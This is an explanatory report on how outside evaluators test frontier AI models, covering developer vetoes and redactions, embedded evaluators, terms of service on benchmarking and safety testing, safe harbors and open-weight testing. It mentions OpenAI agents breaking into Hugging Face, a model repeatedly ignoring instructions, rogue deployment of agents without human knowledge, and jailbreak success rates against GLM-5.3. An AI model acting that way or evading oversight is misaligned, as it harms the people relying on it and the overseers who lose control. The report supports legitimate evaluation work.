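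METR's main capability judgement was partly of that kind. METR did not trust its own measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. If the benchmark scores were still private, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the conclusion, and METR could have appealed only to the informal understanding.

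METR defends the arrangement by arguing that developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and that they can reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. In the footnote, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not intended to claim to have audited anything. METR thinks evaluators and developers can more easily work out how third-party testing should operate without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

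Readers have good reason to believe METR about the reports it published, because it volunteered that OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions. But its assurance cannot cover evaluations that a developer might have stopped. If OpenAI had refused to approve a report, the same contract could have prevented METR from mentioning the refusal.

Payment is a smaller concern with METR. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and free tokens.

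### Silent exit and redaction

A month before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which no company could veto. The report assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored AI.

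METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

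Any company could also leave the exercise for any reason until it approved some of its own information for publication, and METR would not announce that it had left. METR calls this a silent exit. The report names four participants, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company with embarrassing results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw.

Companies could also redact information about themselves or ask METR to make it anonymous. In its redaction summary statement, METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted this in the report. METR decided what counted as important and acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. It also acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text did not mark where.

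METR's own caution also affected the report. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. One reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so the report is little help in judging which one ran the greatest risk.

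A company's ability to withdraw from an evaluation without public notice is a more serious weakness than redaction. A redaction statement can at least warn readers that evidence is missing, but when a company withdraws silently, all its evidence is left out and nobody outside knows. A fixed timetable would help, because readers would notice a missing report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for quarterly reports, and METR designed its own exercise to be repeated periodically, with a second round tentatively planned for late 2026.

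### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models and has asked METR to review several of them. The reviews can be unfavourable. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. After reading additional private material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the argument.

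Anthropic still had a veto over at least one review that METR published that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have stopped publication or redacted any part of their text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions. They based the review on one document, Anthropic's internal risk report from August 2026, and described their work as relatively lightweight.

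They also expected different terms in future, because Anthropic had just announced a new arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and stated that METR would publish its results. This followed a September commitment to stronger outside assessment. The team's six members could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also gave them equipment and a place to work.

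Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information that it set in advance. But Anthropic makes the final decision about whether a particular fact belongs in one of those categories. If METR thought Anthropic was stretching a category to cover an embarrassing fact, it could object but not prevent the redaction.

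The first large result of deep access was the November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked on it from 12 August, two months before the announcement, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

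For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which appears to be a broader power than the one it announced in October. But METR had gained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right to disclose how extensive the redactions were, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

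| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR told readers about changes or removals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Refuse approval | The review did not change conclusions or tone |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave silently; redact or anonymise its own information | Nothing important to the conclusions was missing, except where noted |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions |
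| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence was missing |

Readers can still examine some of the argument. Anthropic measures its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. From the published evidence alone, a reader could reasonably believe the acceleration was much smaller than the factor of two in METR's headline.

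In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as implying that the redacted material contains a stronger case. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. This omission is significant because readers need to know what could stop the trend to judge whether it will continue. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Other specialists, who could not see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

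Deep access also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

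Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An evaluator who saw only the public report would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic on this point. METR could publish its disagreement even though Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR had seen.

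### How much secrecy is justified?

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. EconoTimes reports that the company has compared these evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

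The commercial reason for redaction is self-serving, but it also has some merit as a safety argument. If a faster race between developers is dangerous, publishing methods that speed up research in order to document the danger would do more harm than good. Outsiders cannot judge how many of the November redactions kept such methods from competitors, and a company has an obvious incentive to redact more than that purpose requires.

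Confidential information can also leak from evaluators. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to strictly separated within the organisation. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Incidents like these are a reason to limit the raw data evaluators hold, but a much weaker reason to let developers control the conclusions evaluators publish.

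Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that more evidence should be public. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is very young, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Companies also do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could mark true or false. Cotra concludes that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and that the field cannot develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement.

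The comparison with bank examiners has a serious weakness. Examiners can work in private because they apply established rules, and other examiners would probably reach similar conclusions from the same accounts. Evaluators of advanced AI are still inventing their methods, and other researchers need to see the evidence to find out whether those methods work. Secrecy therefore does more harm now than it would in a mature field. Irene Solaiman, quoted in EconoTimes, raised similar concerns. She said that reviewers need the right expertise, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require access to the weights.

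Another possibility is to show the evidence to a small official audience. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress should see the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A legislature could check the argument without revealing the details to competitors, although its members would need expert help to understand them. METR already reports to Congress in a limited way. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which METR had investigated in August. A few weeks before that investigation, METR had published proposals for how much access outside investigators should have after such incidents and how they should share their findings.

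Evaluators need more than money to be independent. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has little financial need to please developers. But METR cannot buy access to internal models, and a company that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

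### Publishing without access

Outside researchers who have signed no agreement with a developer have no contract preventing them from publishing. METR lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR tested after their release. Without the company's involvement, nobody can test a model that is still inside the company or available only to selected customers. Outsiders then have to rely on the developer's announcements, leaks and general knowledge of the industry.

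Several analyses of this kind covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the capabilities index, reviewed the public evidence on the model in June 2026. Another analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, examined why Mythos had scored so far above the previous trend. One possible explanation was that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computation to train it. But the analysis estimated from Anthropic's total supply of computing power that training had taken around 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend.

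That estimate was openly speculative, and there were no reliable figures for other recent models to compare it with. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new and larger class of Anthropic models. If Anthropic had used more computing power than usual, the jump might be a one-off, and later models might return to a slower pace. Another possibility raised in the analysis was that the jump was smaller than it looked. Anthropic might have optimised its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests.

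The analysis did not need Anthropic's approval, and it could discuss leaks and guesses that an evaluator under an NDA would probably have had to leave out. But it could not settle either question. An embedded evaluator might have answered the question about computing power from Anthropic's training records, but might not have been able to publish the answer, because Anthropic names computing power as commercially sensitive.

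## What can be published about a model reached through a public API?

Anyone who pays for API access can test the model and publish the results without asking the developer, unless the terms of service restrict it. Under an early-access contract, by contrast, an evaluator may need written approval for every report. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns the model's outputs, and the prompts and outputs are the customer's confidential information, not Anthropic's. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement also gave business customers ownership of outputs. An evaluator can therefore usually publish transcripts as well as scores.

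A few providers prohibit publishing benchmarks of their models. More often, the obstacle is a usage rule that forbids the prompts a safety test needs. The provider can enforce this rule by suspending the researcher's account.

### Clauses about benchmarks

Software companies restricted benchmarks long before language models existed. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that stopped customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other vendors copied the term, still known as a DeWitt clause, which leaves buyers with only the results that vendors approve.

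Luma AI, which makes video generators, has a similar clause. *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Luma's ban on publishing "benchmarks or performance information about the Services". "Performance information" is broad enough to cover an informal comparison or a count of how often the model failed to follow instructions.

Fireworks AI, which hosts other developers' downloadable models, restricts the testing itself. Its July 2026 terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Restrictions*, prohibit using the service "for benchmarking or competitive analysis", or otherwise to the company's detriment. The word "competitive" appears to describe only the analysis, so the ban could also apply to noncommercial benchmarking by a university, although ConductAtlas summarises it as a ban on benchmarking for competitive purposes.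 The clause applies only to the Fireworks service, so a researcher with enough hardware could download the same weights and test them elsewhere.

xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, in the June 2025 version, barred customers from using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". The company has since replaced that contract and now calls itself SpaceXSI in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, so a researcher should not assume that the old wording still applies.

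The largest providers are more permissive about ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, expressly allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", and its *Service terms* (2026) add no restriction on benchmarks. Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) have no clause on benchmarks, although Google's general API terms also apply to the Gemini API.

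OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a publicity clause that required customers to get written permission before using OpenAI's name on their websites or in their media, or making public statements about their relationship with OpenAI. Read literally, this could cover a web page of test scores. The clause was more likely meant to stop customers from implying an endorsement, and OpenAI's explicit permission for benchmarking supports that interpretation.

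Google has set stricter conditions for some preview products. The 22 April version of its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026) allowed customers to use these products for evaluation but not to disclose the output to third parties. Google exempted a list of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers used them through its enterprise API. Evaluators could not quote even one answer from a product not on the list, and it is unclear whether a score calculated from many answers would have counted as disclosure. Customers who wanted to publish work connected with Co-Scientist, Google's research assistant, needed a written agreement with Google and had to cite Google's paper on the system. Google has since issued a newer version of these terms.

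A model's features can have separate rules too. Gemini can base its answers on Google Search, but Google prohibits customers from analysing or otherwise learning from those results. It allows them to store the text to evaluate how their own application displays it. A study of how accurately Gemini summarises search results would therefore be hard to do within the terms, even though the same study with search switched off would be fine.

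Researchers who reach a model through a cloud company may have to follow two sets of terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's commercial terms for Claude, and Amazon's own terms govern the cloud service. As of 2025, Amazon and Google both allowed customers to publish benchmarks of their cloud services if the customer included enough information for others to repeat the test and let the cloud company benchmark the customer's products in return. The second condition would matter little to a university but could deter a company.

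| Provider and terms | Rule on benchmarks | Can a customer publish an ordinary test score? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Expressly allowed | Yes |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | No clause | Yes |
| Google, Gemini API, March 2026 | No clause in the additional terms | Yes, if the general API terms allow it |
| Google, preview products, April 2026 | No disclosure of output, with listed exceptions | Unclear for products not on the list |
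| xAI, June 2025, since replaced | No use of tools to benchmark | Not without xAI's agreement |
| Luma AI, May 2026 | No publication of benchmarks or performance information | Not without Luma's agreement |
| Fireworks AI, July 2026 | No use of the service for benchmarking | Not without Fireworks' agreement |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also prohibit customers from using their services to develop competing models, so an organisation that both trains and tests models, such as Ai2, would have to keep its tests of a rival's model separate from its own training. OpenAI's November policy forbids supplying outputs, including those from evaluations, to train substitutes for its models. Because the rule depends on the purpose, posting transcripts so that others can check a result is probably safe, but giving them to a developer as training data is not.

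All three companies also ban reverse engineering, as does Mistral AI in a clause that ConductAtlas quotes. Ordinary tests only observe how a model responds, so they should not count as reverse engineering. A study that tried to recover a model's weights would be much more likely to break the ban.

Evaluators also need to check what a provider may do with their questions. On the unpaid tier of the Gemini API, Google can use prompts and answers to improve its products, except for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. If an evaluator runs a secret test there, the questions could end up in the training data for later models and make those models' scores unreliable. Google does not use prompts from paid accounts this way, and Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on customers' prompts and outputs.

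### Rules against the prompts a safety test needs

Tests of mathematics or coding rarely conflict with a usage policy, but safety tests often do, because the evaluator has to ask for something harmful to find out whether the model will provide it.

OpenAI's November policy prohibits "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", but does not define the second term. Suppose a researcher sends a model 500 harmful requests and counts the refusals, without trying to bypass its safeguards. This is a benchmark, which OpenAI permits, but also a safety test that OpenAI did not request. The permission for benchmarking appears in a passage about training other models and applies only "within these boundaries", so it probably does not override the ban. A researcher who tries to get past the refusals has an even weaker case, because that clearly circumvents safeguards.

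The policy also prohibits attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards or reverse engineering. Researchers who want to compare a model's hidden chain of thought with its visible answer therefore need OpenAI's cooperation.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from bypassing its guardrails "without prior authorization". Its examples include jailbreaking, which means using prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. The policy describes jailbreaking as "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", which could arguably include the researcher's 500 plain requests. Anthropic also says that a blocked request is not in itself evidence of a violation. Google lets Gemini API customers choose their safety settings, though it may review their choices, and forbids them to bypass its protective measures.

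Developers make exceptions to these rules for some researchers. OpenAI grants them to specific partners case by case. These exceptions may require written terms and cover only the approved use. Anthropic runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences through which users can apply for looser safeguards, but approval does not give them permission to attack the safeguards that remain.

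OpenAI also runs a network of outside red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects the members, commissions the work and decides who does it. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme on safety and misuse. All these arrangements give the developer a say in who tests its model.

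Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, examined how usage rules affect researchers more generally. In November 2025 they collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They listed each clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, and looked for equivalents in the other companies' terms. They then grouped the clauses into 15 categories and considered what each would mean for research.

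Anthropic had terms in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit research on how easily people can breach guardrails, whether or not the researchers called it red teaming.

Many of their other examples concern scientists who use a model as a research tool. National security work needed OpenAI's approval, but the researchers found no direct link to a process for requesting it. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, a common task in social science. Rules against impersonating humans could affect psychology experiments that compare people with chatbots.

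The study is a useful guide to what companies prohibit, but it does not show how often they enforce the rules. Davidson and colleagues did not interview affected researchers, and acknowledged that interviews would help test their conclusions. They also have no separate category for bans on publishing benchmarks. They propose that companies add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms, permitting genuine research with ethical oversight.

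### Would a court enforce the terms?

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many restrictions in AI terms of use may be unenforceable in the United States. A licence normally permits someone to use something the licensor owns, but copyright largely does not protect model weights or outputs, so it is unclear what the developer is licensing.

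A developer could instead sue for breach of contract under state law, but federal copyright law can override state claims that would create something like a copyright. Henderson and Lemley think recent court decisions may make such suits harder for developers. They also expect developers to get little help from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers the circumvention of technical locks on copyrighted works. They think bans on building competitors are probably even weaker than bans on harmful uses.

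Henderson and Lemley found that model developers had enforced their terms only by suspending some accounts, and that none had sought monetary penalties or a court order. This is consistent with their argument, but the evidence is limited because companies may have had commercial or public relations reasons not to sue. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers would have fewer ways to stop harmful misuse if the terms were unenforceable. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unlawful.

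Their argument is strongest for outputs and for weights that people already have. An API provider also sells continuing access to its own computers, and it can cut off a customer without holding a copyright.

Even if the terms were enforceable, a researcher who broke them might owe the provider little. Anthropic's commercial terms limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. A group that spent $2,000 on a jailbreak study would normally owe Anthropic no more than that for breaking the contract. The cap does not apply if someone else sues Anthropic because the group violated the usage policy, and Anthropic could still ask a court to order the group to stop.

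Suspension is a more immediate threat. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy, and accepts no liability for the consequences, including lost data. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the agreement dated January 2026, OpenAI can suspend access when the law requires it, when a customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or when necessary to prevent harm. Users can appeal OpenAI's enforcement decisions.

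Researchers who follow the rules can still lose access. With 30 days' notice, Anthropic can end a commercial contract without giving a reason, so in principle it could drop a customer who published a lawful but embarrassing result.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of researchers doing work in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done this most often. Without warning or justification, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model reproduced copyrighted images. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

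Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge how many suspensions were mistakes. They based their account of the wider effects on informal discussions with colleagues, which left out researchers who were too worried to begin. The effects they describe are still plausible. Even if the developer never threatens a lawsuit, a researcher who needs the same account for several unrelated projects may choose a milder test, delay the work or share the findings only with friends.

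### Safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments to protect good-faith research. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed its published rules for finding and reporting flaws. The developer would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. A court or someone else outside the company would need to be able to judge whether researchers had acted in good faith, because a promise that the company could withdraw at its sole discretion would offer little protection. Researchers would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

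This promise would not protect researchers from criminal prosecution. Asking a model for certain images is illegal in some places, whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommended that governments also create protections. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy may not cover all AI research.

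The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, covers account suspension. A developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to use possible harm to its own interests as a reason to restrict research.

Longpre and colleagues examined seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere) and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Several had safe harbors for traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, but these mostly excluded jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and Longpre and colleagues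 found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

#### Could malicious users claim the same protection?

Developers need to stop people from misusing their models, and someone caught asking for malware could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues propose that protection from lawsuits depend on what people do, not on who they are or claim to be. If a dispute arose, researchers would have to show that they had obeyed the law, avoided harm and reported what they found. A criminal who kept a working attack secret and used it would fail that test and get no protection.

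This answer works less well for suspensions. A developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while requests are still arriving, and cannot take back dangerous instructions once the model has produced them. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to it. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data.

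Developers unwilling to share that decision could suspend accounts as they do now but commit to a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers. Appeals are probably enough for a study of biased or offensive answers, but advance approval seems better suited to tests that might yield instructions for a biological weapon, where a mistake could be irreversible. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that advance approval could recreate the existing favouritism if developers chose only a few friendly partners. They had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped researchers get into the company's access programmes.

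#### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The limits of that protection were unclear, and OpenAI's current ban on unsolicited safety testing makes them harder to determine. Anthropic updated its usage policy on 12 November 2026. ConductAtlas reports that the new version added warnings to the possible penalties and introduced the Cyber Verification Program. Warnings are an improvement for researchers who have misunderstood a rule, but Anthropic can still suspend someone on suspicion alone.

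The broadest attempt at a common standard came from HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes in which organisations invite outsiders to find security flaws. On 20 January it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which its customers can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. These commitments closely resemble the legal safe harbor of 2024. HackerOne's announcement does not mention protection from account suspension.

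The framework covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a bank adopted it for a chatbot built on another company's model, a researcher could test the chatbot with the bank's permission but might still violate the model provider's terms.

HackerOne did not name any adopters when it announced the framework. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers do not adopt the framework automatically. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, so researchers can check a company's status before they start. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

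According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. That definition fits a search for security holes better than a study of how often a model disobeys instructions, which may produce a percentage but no particular flaw to report.

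## What changes when anyone can download the weights?

When anyone can download a model's weights, outside researchers can run their own copies, so a developer that objects to a test can't cut off their access by suspending an account, as an API provider can. Researchers can also examine and alter the model's internals, and they can keep the exact files they tested after the developer moves to a newer version. But some of the most informative tests of a downloadable model cost more than most outsiders can spend, and two groups with identical weights can still get different scores.

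### Testing without the developer's involvement

Common licences for weights place few restrictions on evaluators. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence in June 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The MIT licence has no clause on testing or benchmarks, and it lets anyone use, copy, modify and publish the software "without restriction". ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces this wording as part of the licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. "Publish" here refers to copies of the software, but evaluators don't need permission to publish findings about it if nothing in the licence restricts doing so.

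*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the one condition Moonshot added for Kimi K2. A company must display the model's name prominently if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. A research paper would not trigger that condition. Evaluators should still read the licence for each new model, since Moonshot's terms for Kimi K2 do not automatically apply to Kimi K3. Meta's commercial restrictions on Muse Spark Open might matter to a firm that charges for its tests. Anyone who rents access from a hosting company must also follow the host's terms, which sometimes ban benchmarking.

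METR labels three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement," which is some evidence that how a model is released affects how independent its evaluations are. The evidence is modest because METR could also test a closed model through a public API without involving the company, and because all three reports date from the first half of 2025.

The US government has a longer and more recent record. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in the newest notices from its parent agency, NIST) has evaluated a series of downloadable Chinese models. The latest is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released on 14 August 2026. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

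In July, CAISI had tested Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the leading US models but above GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the same month, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier.

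CAISI began its series of evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025, when it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

These evaluators can contradict a developer without its approval. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the claim with PortBench, a private set of tasks in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable on this test than even the older Opus 4.6.

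Several groups can also test the same model independently. Four organisations published results on GLM-5.3 within about six weeks. Twelve days after CAISI's assessment, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

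Anthropic sells competing models, so readers have reason to want its findings checked. Anyone with the hardware can check the GLM-5.3 results by trying to bypass the model's safeguards on a private copy. In the other half of Anthropic's comparison, Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. That result is harder to check because Anthropic's usage policy bars customers from trying to bypass those safeguards without authorisation.

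CAISI's comparisons have a similar gap. To measure abilities, CAISI tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters and other system-level safeguards that the public versions have. An outsider can repeat CAISI's public tests on GLM-5.2 but not on those versions of the American models.

An evaluator that is independent of the developer can still have interests of its own. CAISI is a US government body that compares Chinese models with American ones, so a reader might suspect it of favouring American companies. On GLM-5.2, at least, UK AISI reached a similar result. CAISI judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises.

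The main disadvantage of testing without the developer is that results often come too late to affect the release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026) published CAISI's findings on 17 July, when nobody could have recalled the copies. Evaluators had a little time with Kimi K3 because Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights later, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so Moonshot could in principle have taken it into account.

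The early start limited what the two institutes could test. They ran only selected cyber evaluations because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so the estimate has a wider confidence interval than those for the other models.

### What an evaluator can do with the weights

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can record its activations, the internal signals that each input produces. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The evaluator runs several hundred prompts of each kind, saves the activations from one layer of the model, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. If the classifier also works on new prompts, the activations carry information about whether the model is being tested. This does not prove that the information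 affects the model's behaviour, so the evaluator can then alter the signal while the model runs and see whether its answers change.

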